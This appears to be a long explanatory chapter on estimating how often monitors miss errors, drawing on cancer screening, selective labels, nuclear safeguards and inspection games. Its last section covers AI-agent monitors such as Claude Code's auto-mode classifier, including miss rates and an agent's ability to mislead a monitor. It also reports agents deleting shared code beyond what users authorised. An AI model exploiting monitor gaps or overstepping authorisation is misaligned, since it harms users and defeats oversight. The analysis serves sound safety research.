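The three monitors complement each other well. Together they catch 48% of the errors, close to the 51% expected if they caught errors independently. But their false alarms add up in almost the same way, and two of the three reject correct results nearly as often as wrong ones. The system discards 41% of all images, yet the error rate among the rest falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Discarding 41% at random would have removed 41% of the errors, compared with the monitors' 48%. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

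The researchers then degraded the images without retraining anything. The network's error rate rose to 29% in the heaviest simulated fog and 82% under the heaviest noise. These increases are far larger than the few percentage points that a Clopper–Pearson interval from thousands of images allows. The image monitor caught every error under heavy noise, but only because it rejected every image. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor, with the same thresholds, missed 85% of those errors.

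## Cancer screening where only flagged patients are checked

Doctors who screen men for prostate cancer usually learn the right answer only for the men whom the test flags, whereas the engineers who tested the runway monitors knew it for every image and could count every miss. The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level in the blood tends to rise with cancer. For years, doctors usually recommended a biopsy when the level passed about 4 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). The PSA test is the monitor, the threshold is the protocol and the biopsy is the audit. Few men below the threshold had a biopsy, so most of their cancers were never recorded as misses.

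Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. They describe a test by its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased people it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it does not flag. Sensitivity is 1 minus the miss rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. If doctors check mainly people who test positive, the records overstate sensitivity and understate specificity.

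### Estimating the missing cancers

In 2003, Rinaa Punglia and colleagues published an attempt to estimate the missing cancers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Karr (2003), in *Lowdown on PSA levels*, describes the study. It used records of 6,691 men who took part in a screening programme in St. Louis between 1995 and 2001. Only 705 of them (11%) had a biopsy, because their PSA exceeded 2.6 ng/mL, a rectal examination was suspicious, or both. The correction went roughly like this:

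1. Among the 705 men with a biopsy, the researchers fitted a model that predicts cancer from factors such as PSA level, age, race, family history and the rectal examination.
2. They applied the model to the other 5,986 men to estimate how likely a biopsy was to find cancer in each.
3. They recalculated the test's accuracy as if all 6,691 men had had a biopsy.

At a threshold of 4.1 ng/mL, the corrected figures implied that the test missed 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men. But the correction also raised the test's area under the curve (AUC) from 0.69 to 0.86 for men under 60. The AUC is the probability that a random man with cancer has a higher PSA than a random man without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The uncorrected AUC was lower because it included only men who had biopsies, most of whom had a raised PSA, and left out the many healthy men with low readings whom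 the test had classified correctly.

Punglia and colleagues acknowledged that factors outside their model could influence both who had a biopsy and who had cancer. SWOG, an American network for cancer trials, later reported that biopsy patterns varied widely among more than 17,000 men in two prevention trials. Its statistician Catherine Tangen said her team had assumed that diagnosis was uniform but found that it was not.

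### The Begg–Greenes correction

The simplest correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, needs only the test results and the outcomes of the checks:

sensitivity = P(+)·P(D|+) / [ P(+)·P(D|+) + P(−)·P(D|−) ].

P(+) is the share of all people who test positive, and P(−) is the share who test negative. P(D|+) and P(D|−) are the shares of each group who have the disease, estimated from the people in that group who had the definitive check.

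*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. The test flags 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 it doesn't flag, 40 have a biopsy and 5 turn out to have cancer. Among patients with a biopsy, the test flagged 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only three quarters of the flagged patients and a tenth of the others had a biopsy, so the correction scales the 50 cancers up to about 67 and the 5 up to about 50. This lowers sensitivity to 67/117, or 57%, and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

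The formula assumes that, among people with the same test result, whether someone is checked is unrelated to whether they have the disease. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the disease shares in each group are unbiased if only the test result determines who gets checked, but may be biased if doctors also use other information about the patient. Suppose doctors chose the 40 passed patients because they had symptoms, and only 9 of the other 360 have cancer. The test then missed 14 cancers rather than 50, and its sensitivity is about 83%. Punglia's model weakens the assumption by including more factors, but still requires that no important factor is missing.

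An operator has the same problem if reviewers choose which of the monitor's passed cases to check. Choosing cases that look odd would make the monitor seem worse than it is, while choosing short, simple logs may make it seem better. A random draw avoids both errors because the operator knows how each case entered the sample.

### When the audits find few misses

Even with a random sample, the corrected estimate depends heavily on a few cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the estimated sensitivity is 77% if 2 cancers are found among the 40 passed patients, 87% if 1 is found, and 100% if none are. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had the definitive check and the true AUC was 0.75. The corrected estimates were nearly right on average, but five repetitions on the same simulated patients gave values from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 repetitions, the 95%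 confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

Resampling the data does not fix this, because if the original sample has no misses, the resamples won't either. One published study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single miss would have reduced it to 70%. They made a similar objection to Punglia's result. The corrected data contained no cancers among the roughly 2,300 men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9 ng/mL. One cancer in that group would have lowered the AUC from 0.86 to about 0.78, and Cronin and Vickers estimated that the group probably had well over 100 cancers.

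That estimate came from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis after seven years, whatever his PSA. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, reported the results for its placebo group in 2005. Of 5,587 men who had a biopsy, 1,225 had cancer. The figures convert into the following error rates:

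| PSA threshold (ng/mL) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16.6% | 61.1% |
| 2.1 | 47.4% | 27.5% |
| 3.1 | 67.8% | 13.3% |
| 4.1 | 79.5% | 6.2% |

At the usual threshold, the test missed about four cancers in five. Punglia's estimates of 82% and 65% were therefore about right, although the AUC of 0.86 looks too high compared with the trial's 0.68. The comparison is rough because the trial admitted only men aged 55 or over with a starting PSA of 3.0 or less, which makes accurate testing harder, and because about a third of the men in the analysis never had a biopsy.

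The miss rate also depends on what counts as harm. Only about a fifth of the graded cancers in the trial had a Gleason grade of 7 or more, which marks the more aggressive tumours. PSA separated the most aggressive cancers from the rest much better, with an AUC of 0.83. Some of the missed cancers would never have made anyone ill. Likewise, an operator who counts every minor rule violation as harmful will measure a different miss rate from one who counts only serious damage.

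### A monitor with 900 unreviewed cases

Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 cases and flags 100. Reviewers examine only the flagged cases and find that 40 are harmful. The records then contain 40 harmful cases, all of them flagged, so the monitor's apparent sensitivity is 100%. The same would be true of any monitor that flagged at least one harmful case, however many it missed.

Now the operator draws 90 of the 900 passed cases at random, and reviewers find 2 harmful ones. Each audited case represents ten passed cases, so the estimate is 20 missed cases and a sensitivity of 40/60, or 67%. A Clopper–Pearson interval, the kind used for the aircraft shield, puts the harmful share of passed cases between 0.27% and 7.8%. This corresponds to between 2 and 70 missed cases and a sensitivity between 36% and 94%. The two harmful cases prove that the sensitivity is below 100%, but 90 audits are too few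 to estimate it precisely.

The operator could audit a larger share of borderline cases and weight the findings to correct for this. Suppose 100 of the 900 cases scored just below the threshold, and the operator audits 50 of those and 40 of the other 800. Each miss found in the borderline group then represents 2 misses, and each one found in the low-score group represents 20. If reviewers find two borderline misses and no others, the estimated sensitivity is 91%. One additional low-score miss would reduce it to about 63%. This design works well when the harmful actions the monitor misses score just below the threshold, and poorly when some of them get very low scores.

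### How many clean audits a claim needs

If a share p of passed cases is harmful, the chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Even if all 90 audits had been clean, the harmful share could still be as high as 3.3%, which would mean about 29 missed cases and a sensitivity of 58%. 300 clean audits support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. To claim that fewer than one passed case in a million is harmful, the operator needs about three million clean audits.

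The deployment with 10,000 actions a day passes about 9,900 of them, so collecting three million passed actions would take ten months even if reviewers audited every one. At a rate of one in a million, between three and four harmful actions would still get through each year. This estimate is also valid only if the harmful share stays the same for all ten months. If the agent changes in the sixth month, the audits from the first five months apply only to the old version.

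### The price of an audit

A random audit is a form of probing, so a certainty-equivalent policy would never run one. Cronin and Vickers suggest that researchers could plan for verification bias by giving the definitive check to a random sample of people with negative results. They add that some healthy people would then undergo unnecessary procedures, with discomfort and possible complications.

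The largest harms of screening may come after the check. The National Cancer Institute's *Prostate Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* warns that screening detects some cancers that would never have caused significant problems, and that treatment often leaves men with erectile dysfunction or incontinence. Karr reports that Fritz Schröder and Ries Kranse, in an editorial on Punglia's study, argued that a lower PSA threshold would increase such overdiagnosis and was not ready for routine use. More biopsies would give a better estimate of the miss rate, but would not necessarily help patients.

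Reading an agent's logs is much less invasive, but it takes time. In the earlier case, the miss rate rises unnoticed from 5% to 30%, which adds a loss of 250 a day, and each audit adds a loss of 0.5. About one in 33,000 passed actions is harmful at the higher rate, so random audits would add a loss of about 16,500 on average before finding the first miss, the same as 66 days of undetected deterioration. That miss would not prove that the rate had risen, because 33,000 audits have a 15% chance of finding at least one miss even at the old rate.

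### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in comparing machine-learning models with human judges. A court learns whether a defendant on bail will return only if the judge grants release, so when a model would release someone the judge detained, there is no recorded outcome for that decision. The missing outcomes are those of detained defendants, whereas in screening they are mostly those of patients who weren't flagged. An oversight protocol can have both gaps, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done, and harm from a passed action may go unnoticed.

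The contraction method uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose that judges receive comparable cases, and that for every 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict one releases 70. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and counts as detained the 20 the model ranks as riskiest. The researcher then compares the failures among the remaining 70 with those among the strict judge's 70. The comparison is valid even if the judges saw something in court that isn't in the data.

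Contraction cannot evaluate a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge did. An operator whose teams use different thresholds faces a similar limit, but the strictest team sets it. That team has the lowest threshold and reviews the most cases, so its records can be used to test any higher threshold, but they contain nothing about the cases that every team passed.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that standard corrections for sample selection often fail here even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. These corrections typically give more weight to cases that were unlikely to receive a label, so they have nothing to weight when a kind of case never receives one. For this reason, Cronin and Vickers advise against corrected estimates at PSA levels where no man has a biopsy. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems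 when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes selective labels as the core obstacle to testing AI in high-stakes decisions, because the available data come from the decision process that the AI is supposed to improve.

### Apple tasting

A related theory, called apple tasting, covers how a learner should act when its own decisions determine which labels it receives. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to work by David Helmbold and colleagues from 1992 and 2000. A worker in a packing plant sees apples one at a time and has to spot the rotten ones by appearance, but must taste an apple to find out whether it is good. Fraud control has the same structure, since a bank must investigate a transaction to learn at once whether it is fraudulent.

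*Apple Tasting* (2023) studies a learner that sees one case at each of T steps, predicts 0 or 1, and learns the true label only after predicting 1. The learner's *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in a given class. The paper defines the class as learnable if some algorithm has expected regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per case goes to zero. When one rule in the class is always right, the expected number of mistakes stays bounded, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on the class.

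A simple case shows where a square root can come from. Suppose a kind of action has always been harmless, but may become harmful at some unknown moment in the next T cases and stay so. The operator audits each case with probability ε. If the change never happens, the operator does about εT needless audits. If it does, about 1/ε harmful actions get through before an audit finds one. When the two errors are equally bad, ε = 1/√T keeps the larger of these two numbers as small as possible. For 10,000 cases, this means auditing 1%, with about 100 needless audits or about 100 misses. If each miss causes a loss of 1,000 and each audit a loss of 0.5, the best audit rate rises to 45%.

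Helmbold's STAP algorithm uses random audits of this sort. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes it as tasting some of the apples it would otherwise leave alone. The paper adapts STAP to a classifier that decides when to ask an expert for a label. Because some actions were much more common than others, the adapted version keeps a separate error count for each kind of action and asks more often when the imbalance is large. An operator who audits agents could do the same, since a single random sample would contain few examples of rare kinds of action.

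In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses the order in which it considers a fixed set of cases. An operator can do this when reviewing a backlog of logs, but not when they must decide on each action as it arrives.

### Auditors who make mistakes

So far, the audit has always revealed the truth. A biopsy does not, because the needle samples only a few places in the gland and can miss a tumour. In the St. Louis study, doctors usually took five to eight samples. If an auditor recognises a share s of harmful cases and wrongly condemns a share f of harmless ones, the share of audits that report harm is

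s·p + f·(1 − p),

where p is the true harmful share. An operator who knows s and f can solve for p, but when p is small, a small error in f ruins the estimate. In the deployment with 10,000 actions a day, one passed action in 198,000 is harmful. An auditor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would report about 1,980 harmless actions for every real miss.

Auditors also need a larger sample if they miss some harmful cases. If they recognise 80% of them, the upper limit on the rate of harm after n clean audits is about 3/(0.8n), so showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3.75 million clean audits. If neither the monitor nor the auditors can recognise a kind of harm, no number of audits will reveal it.

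In the example with 1,000 cases, if the auditor overlooks the same share of harmful cases among flagged and passed cases, the factor s cancels and the estimated sensitivity stays the same, although the operator still underestimates the number of misses. But if the auditor finds every harmful case among the flagged cases and only half of those among the passed cases, the audit will find about 1 miss in 90 passed cases instead of 2, and the estimated sensitivity rises from 67% to 80%.

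Medical researchers call such unequal checks *differential verification*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the standard X-ray examination of the arteries, and the researchers relied on a different reference standard for the other 74. Reviewers of AI agents could easily check flagged and passed cases differently too, because they know that a flagged case may contain a problem. Mixing the two kinds of cases and hiding the monitor's score would remove that cue.

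### Noisy monitors and a check on labelled data

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines fallible monitors with random audits. In one test, a classifier had to label tissue images from several hospitals as tumour or not. Each change of hospital altered how the images looked and could make the classifier perform worse. The monitors checked for signs that the data had changed, such as less confident predictions, and did not judge individual cases.

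The system uses these signals to choose repairs and to decide how many labels to request. It decides separately whether the classifier may keep working. To do this, it draws cases at random from a window of 1,024 recent ones, obtains their true labels, and adds a safety margin to their error rate. If the total, which the paper calls a certificate, is at most 20%, the classifier keeps working. Otherwise the system hands cases to a fallback such as human review and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier version.

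Lamaakal and colleagues then added noise to the monitors' values. A violation is a time step when the deployed system's error rate exceeds 20%, and an unneeded intervention is one made when the error rate is already acceptable.

| Noise level | Total cost | Violations | Steps to recover | Unneeded interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 25.1 | 0 | 64 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 26.0 | 1 | 70 | 15% |
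| 0.75 | 27.3 | 2 | 78 | 18% |

At the highest noise level, costs rose by 11% and two violations occurred. Without noise, removing the certificate produced seven violations, and a system that only raised alarms had 46. The certificate plausibly also limited the damage from noise, since a misleading signal alone could not authorise the classifier to continue. But the paper doesn't report a run with noisy monitors and no certificate, so the size of that effect is unknown.

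The noise did not affect the labels, which arrived 50 steps late but were always correct, so the experiment tested an inaccurate monitor with error-free audits. If the auditors had missed half the classifier's errors, they would have measured a true error rate of 30% as 15%. The guarantee also requires a random sample from the current window. Lamaakal and colleagues recommend reserving some labels for random audits when the operator wants to use the rest on suspicious cases.

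The published settings are also hard to reconcile with the results. The system requests at most 64 labels at a time, which makes the safety margin at least 0.30 under the paper's formula. The certificate would therefore exceed the 20% limit even if all 64 predictions were correct, and the system could never resume normal work. The experiments must have used more labels per certificate or a different margin, so they are weak evidence for the guarantee as written.

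The margin would be far too wide for rare harms in any case, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1. Certifying an error rate of 0.1% would take about 18 million labels without an error, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule for a single sample of fixed size. Part of the difference comes from allowing the result to be checked at any time, but most of it comes from the inequality.

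When harm is rare, a monitor that passes every action would stay under a 20% error limit indefinitely. A useful certificate would therefore have to limit the share of passed actions that are harmful, rather than the overall error rate.

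## Nuclear material accounting

Unlike a tumour in PSA screening, a party under inspection may change its conduct once it learns how the inspectors work. International nuclear inspection allows for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that civil plants have not lost material that someone could turn into a weapon. Its goals specify how likely inspectors should be to detect a loss and how often they may raise a false alarm, so the stated guarantee includes a miss rate.

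### The material balance

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. The material passes through as liquid and powder, so the operator has to weigh and sample it instead of counting pieces. At the end of each period the operator calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends the year with 430 kg. Then 20 kg are unaccounted for. In a store of countable items, the result should be zero, and according to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, any other figure needs an investigation. In a plant that handles bulk material, a nonzero result is normal because every term in the balance has a measurement error.

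Whether 20 kg is a lot depends on the standard deviation of the balance, σ. The glossary lists the relative errors that inspectors expect, which date from the 1970s. For plants that enrich, fabricate or reprocess material, these errors range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing. An error of 1% on 8,000 kg a year is 80 kg, so a difference of 20 kg is unremarkable.

The error in the total depends heavily on whether the measurement errors are random or systematic. If the plutonium arrives in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each measurement has an independent error of 1%, the errors largely cancel and the total has a standard deviation of 4 kg. If one miscalibrated instrument causes all 400 errors, they add up to 80 kg. Repeating the measurements reduces random error but not systematic error, just as a second monitor adds little if it shares the first one's mistakes.

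### Detection goals

The IAEA states its goals in terms of a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The IAEA's current glossary gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability, while the 2001 edition allowed up to 5%. When inspectors check stored items, they choose a 90%, 50% or 20% probability of detecting a loss.

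The chosen level determines how many items they check. With N items in store, and at least D of them affected if a significant quantity is missing, the IAEA uses the sample size

n = N · (1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the accepted probability of missing the loss. Take 500 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. A missing 8 kg affects at least four of them, so inspectors must check 219 containers for 90% detection, 80 for 50%, and 28 for 20%. The formula uses the smallest possible D, which is the hardest case for a random sample, and so covers every other case as well.

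It also assumes that inspectors recognise every affected container they check. If they recognise only 80%, a sample of 219 gives a detection probability of about 82% instead of 90%. The glossary warns that the probability achieved can differ from the level chosen.

### The smallest loss a balance can detect

Inspectors compare the material unaccounted for across the whole plant with an alarm threshold. If nothing is missing and the measurement errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 1.645σ causes a false alarm in 5% of years. A real loss must be another 1.645σ above that threshold to trigger the alarm 95% of the time. The smallest loss detectable at that rate is therefore 3.29σ, or 263 kg at the plant with σ = 80 kg.

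| False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Smallest loss | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 263 kg | 33 |
| 1% | 90% | 289 kg | 36 |
| 1% | 50% | 186 kg | 23 |
| 1% | 20% | 119 kg | 15 |

The balance cannot detect a loss of 8 kg reliably enough to meet even the weakest of these requirements, because such a loss raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6.1%. Detecting it with the error rates in the first row would require a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput, which is 1/33 of the expected error.

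The same instruments would be good enough at a plant that handles up to about 240 kg a year. Measurement error grows with throughput, but the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. An AI operator whose monitor has a fixed miss rate has a similar problem. The number of harmful actions that get through grows with the number the agents attempt, but the harm the operator can tolerate may not grow with it.

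### Miller's criticism and the additional measures

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal and says that Miller pointed to both technical and political obstacles. The arithmetic above is the technical obstacle. Not everyone agreed, and in July of the same year the American Physical Society published a symposium that included J. E. Lovett's paper *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective* (APS 1990).

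The IAEA supplements the yearly balance with seals, cameras, radiation detectors, more frequent balances, and short-notice or unannounced visits.

More frequent balances mainly help inspectors detect losses sooner. In near-real-time accounting, the operator keeps records detailed enough for inspectors to draw up a balance, for example, every month. Suppose each monthly balance has a σ of 7 kg, about 1% of a month's throughput. With a 5% false-alarm rate each month, a loss of 23 kg within one month has a 95% chance of raising an alarm. But the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 46%, if the months are independent. Holding the yearly false-alarm rate at 5% raises the loss that can be detected with 95% probability to 30 kg. That is still nearly four significant quantities, but inspectors would learn of it within weeks. In 2001 the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium was detection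 within one month, unless the agency had already concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

The extra balances do not improve the guarantee for the total lost over a year, so the figure of 263 kg stands. In *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) consider a fixed total loss that may be spread over the periods in any pattern. They look for the test with the highest detection probability against the worst pattern, at a given false-alarm rate. If the errors are normally distributed and timing does not matter, that test adds up all the balances. The intermediate stocktakings cancel from the sum, because each is the closing stock of one period and the opening stock of the next. A test designed for one pattern could detect that pattern better, but would do worse against others.

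Seals, cameras and radiation detectors can register whether someone has opened a container or moved material, whereas the material balance has to reveal a small difference between two large totals. A camera might well reveal a loss of 8 kg, but the probability that it would is much harder to calculate. The 2001 glossary describes detection probability as quantifiable only for work that involves accounting. Plant design can also make direct checks harder. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) predicted that automation and remote handling would make some material less accessible for verification.

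For visits on random dates, the IAEA calculates the chance that a visit takes place while evidence is still present and that the inspectors recognise it. If evidence lasts ten days, there is a 28% chance that at least one of twelve random visits a year takes place during that time. If inspectors recognise the evidence 80% of the time, the detection probability is 23%.

Together, these measures make detection earlier and more likely. The yearly accounts alone still cannot detect 8 kg of missing material, and no single detection probability describes the whole system.

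### Inspection games

In an inspection, the inspected party chooses what the tester is looking for, and may do so after studying the test, whereas in an ordinary statistical test nature determines it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) therefore extends the usual theory of testing by treating inspection as a game between two players. Unlike Witsenhausen's two controllers, these players do not share a goal.

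A small example shows how this changes the guarantee. An inspector can check only one of two stores. The instruments detect a loss 90% of the time in store A and 60% of the time in store B:

| | Loss in store A | Loss in store B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks A | 90% | 0% |
| Inspector checks B | 0% | 60% |

If past losses were equally common in both stores, the best rule on average is to check A every time, which detects 45% of losses. But if the other side knows the rule, the detection probability can drop to zero. If the inspector instead picks at random, choosing A with probability 40% and B with probability 60%, the detection probability is 36% wherever the loss occurs, and no other rule guarantees more. This is nine percentage points below the average for always checking A, but it does not depend on predicting what the other side will do. The random rule also sends the inspector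 more often to B, which has the weaker instruments.

This guarantee holds even if the other side knows the probabilities of 40% and 60%, provided it cannot predict the individual draw. The guarantee also requires a complete list of stores, because a loss in a third store would go undetected under either rule.

The corresponding bound for a monitor of AI agents would use the highest miss rate for any one kind of harmful action instead of the average miss rate over a test set.

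### Deterrence

Detection can also deter violations. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, a passenger who cares only about money is indifferent between paying and not paying when inspectors check 5% of journeys. At 4%, the expected fine falls to 2.40 euros, and every such passenger stops paying. A slight reduction in checks can thus change behavior completely, and data from before the reduction would not predict the change.

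Munich's fares and check rates roughly matched the formula, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas the model predicts that they would cover all of it. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random and that some regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time.

In the version for arms control, a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if inspectors detect it. Leaving false alarms aside, it complies if the probability of a miss is below

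b / (b + d).

When the gain from an undetected diversion (d) equals the loss from being caught (b), a detection probability just above 50% is enough to deter it. At the reprocessing plant, the yearly balance has a 6.1% chance of detecting that 8 kg is missing, so it deters a diversion of that size only if b is more than 15 times d. An inspector can seldom know b or d, so deterrence is a weaker basis for a guarantee than a measured detection rate.

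False alarms harm both the inspector and the state. Suppose the inspector decides privately whether to verify. If the state were certain to comply, the inspector would do better to skip verification and avoid false alarms, but then the state would have no reason to comply. Avenhaus shows that if the inspector instead commits publicly to a test in advance, there is an equilibrium in which the state complies.

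The false-alarm rate needed to deter diversion depends on the accuracy of the accounts. Suppose a state gains as much from an undetected diversion as it loses from a detected one, and a false alarm does it a tenth as much damage as a detected violation. At the plant with σ = 80 kg, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would then deter a diversion of 263 kg. Deterring a diversion of 8 kg would require a rate of about 48%, or a false alarm nearly every other year.

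### Histories that produce identical measurements

The plant's accounts contain a little information even about a loss of 8 kg, and more accurate instruments would provide more. In other cases the measurements contain none. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studies a mobile phone network in which a learned controller distributes traffic among radio cells. A monitor estimates the load and hands control to a simpler, verified fallback when the load approaches a limit. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an adversary may own, and others come from counters inside the base stations, which the adversary cannot alter.

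For example, if a pressure vessel has three gauges, at most one of which is corrupt, and they read 5, 5 and 9, the pressure is 5. If there are only two gauges and they read 5 and 9, the pressure could be either, because the readings could be the same whichever gauge is corrupt.

If 5 is safe and 9 is not, any rule based on these readings must give the same verdict in both cases. A rule that lets the process continue misses every unsafe case with these readings, while one that stops it raises a false alarm in every safe case. The adversary decides how often each case occurs, so there is no fixed error rate to measure. More test data, a better model or unlimited computing time would not help. According to Al-Eryani, earlier work on runtime assurance assumed that the monitor made either no errors or random errors at a known rate.

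If an adversary may control q measurement channels, the channels left after removing any 2q must determine the state. The number doubles because the monitor must discount both the channels the adversary controls and an equal number it might have controlled instead. Measuring a single pressure when one gauge may be corrupt therefore requires three gauges. Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a linear system with noise-free measurements, if the monitor may intervene only once the true state has left its permitted range. The proof of necessity also assumes that the controller can bring about the hidden unsafe state.

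A monitor that may intervene earlier can keep the system safe without the condition. It considers every state consistent with the measurements, and hands over control if any of them lies outside the permitted range. Al-Eryani simulated several monitors under the same attack, with a load limit of 1:

| Monitor | Highest load | Handover to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one consistent estimate, chosen by the adversary | 52.9 | Never |
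| Hands over when the estimates disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Considers all consistent states | 0.58 | Step 13 |

The last monitor cannot miss an unsafe state, because the states it checks always include the true one, provided any measurement noise stays within the assumed limits. The drawback is lower availability, as it was for the aircraft shields that left runs stuck. An adversary can trigger the fallback at will, and in some systems the set of possible states grows so large that the fallback runs permanently.

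To keep the system both safe and available, the operator needs measurements that the adversary cannot influence. In Al-Eryani's network of six cells, two trusted counters allowed the monitor to tolerate one corrupt phone-based channel. With three counters, it could tolerate corruption of all six channels, because three are enough to reconstruct the load in every cell without the phones.

These numbers apply to one small linear model, and the calculation is sensitive to small fitting errors. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to data with an error of only 0.14%, the calculated tolerance rose from one corrupt channel to three, although the true tolerance was still one. The error made some indistinguishable states look distinguishable. Requiring a minimum margin between states restored the correct answer.

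The same argument applies to a monitor that only compares what several agents report. Al-Eryani tested one that gave five agents trust scores according to how well their reports agreed. It worked when one agent was wrong, lowering that agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when all five reported honestly on corrupted measurements, no score fell below 0.48, even as the load left the safe range. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by measuring a random sample of items themselves instead of relying on the operator's figures. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a log of its actions that the agent can neither write nor edit.

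## Language-model monitors of AI agents

A log that an agent cannot edit is useful only if something reads it. Developers use language models to read these logs and have begun to publish how often the models make mistakes.

### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It runs commands and changes files on the user's computer, and for a long time it asked permission first. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model gives or refuses the permission instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

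1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. The classifier checks everything else. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of the commands.
3. A fast first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage votes to block, a second stage reads the same material again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
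5. A blocked agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot use them to mislead the classifier. Other monitors read the agent's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, these monitors outperform those that see only actions, and longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The two approaches can complement each other, since the reasoning may look innocent when the command is harmful, and vice versa.

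### Published error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and, separately, on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company. In the overeager cases, the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting shared branches of code when asked to tidy up.

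| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears 95% of the false alarms but also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. This works better than adjusting the first stage's threshold. Under the normal-curve model used earlier, a first stage with its threshold set to reach 0.4% false alarms by itself would miss about 41% of overeager actions.

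In the worked example, the full system would raise about 40 false alarms a day and miss about 62 harmful actions a year. The second figure is very uncertain because the 17% miss rate behind it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate is 8% to 30%, or 30 to 110 missed actions a year. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or a later check flagged, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

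In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up has not necessarily agreed to the deletion of a colleague's work. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

The chance that a dangerous action gets through also depends on what the agent does after a block. If it keeps trying equally dangerous actions, up to three in total, and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%. Anthropic reports that a blocked agent usually finds a safer path, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the miss rate per action alone.

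### Comparison with human approval

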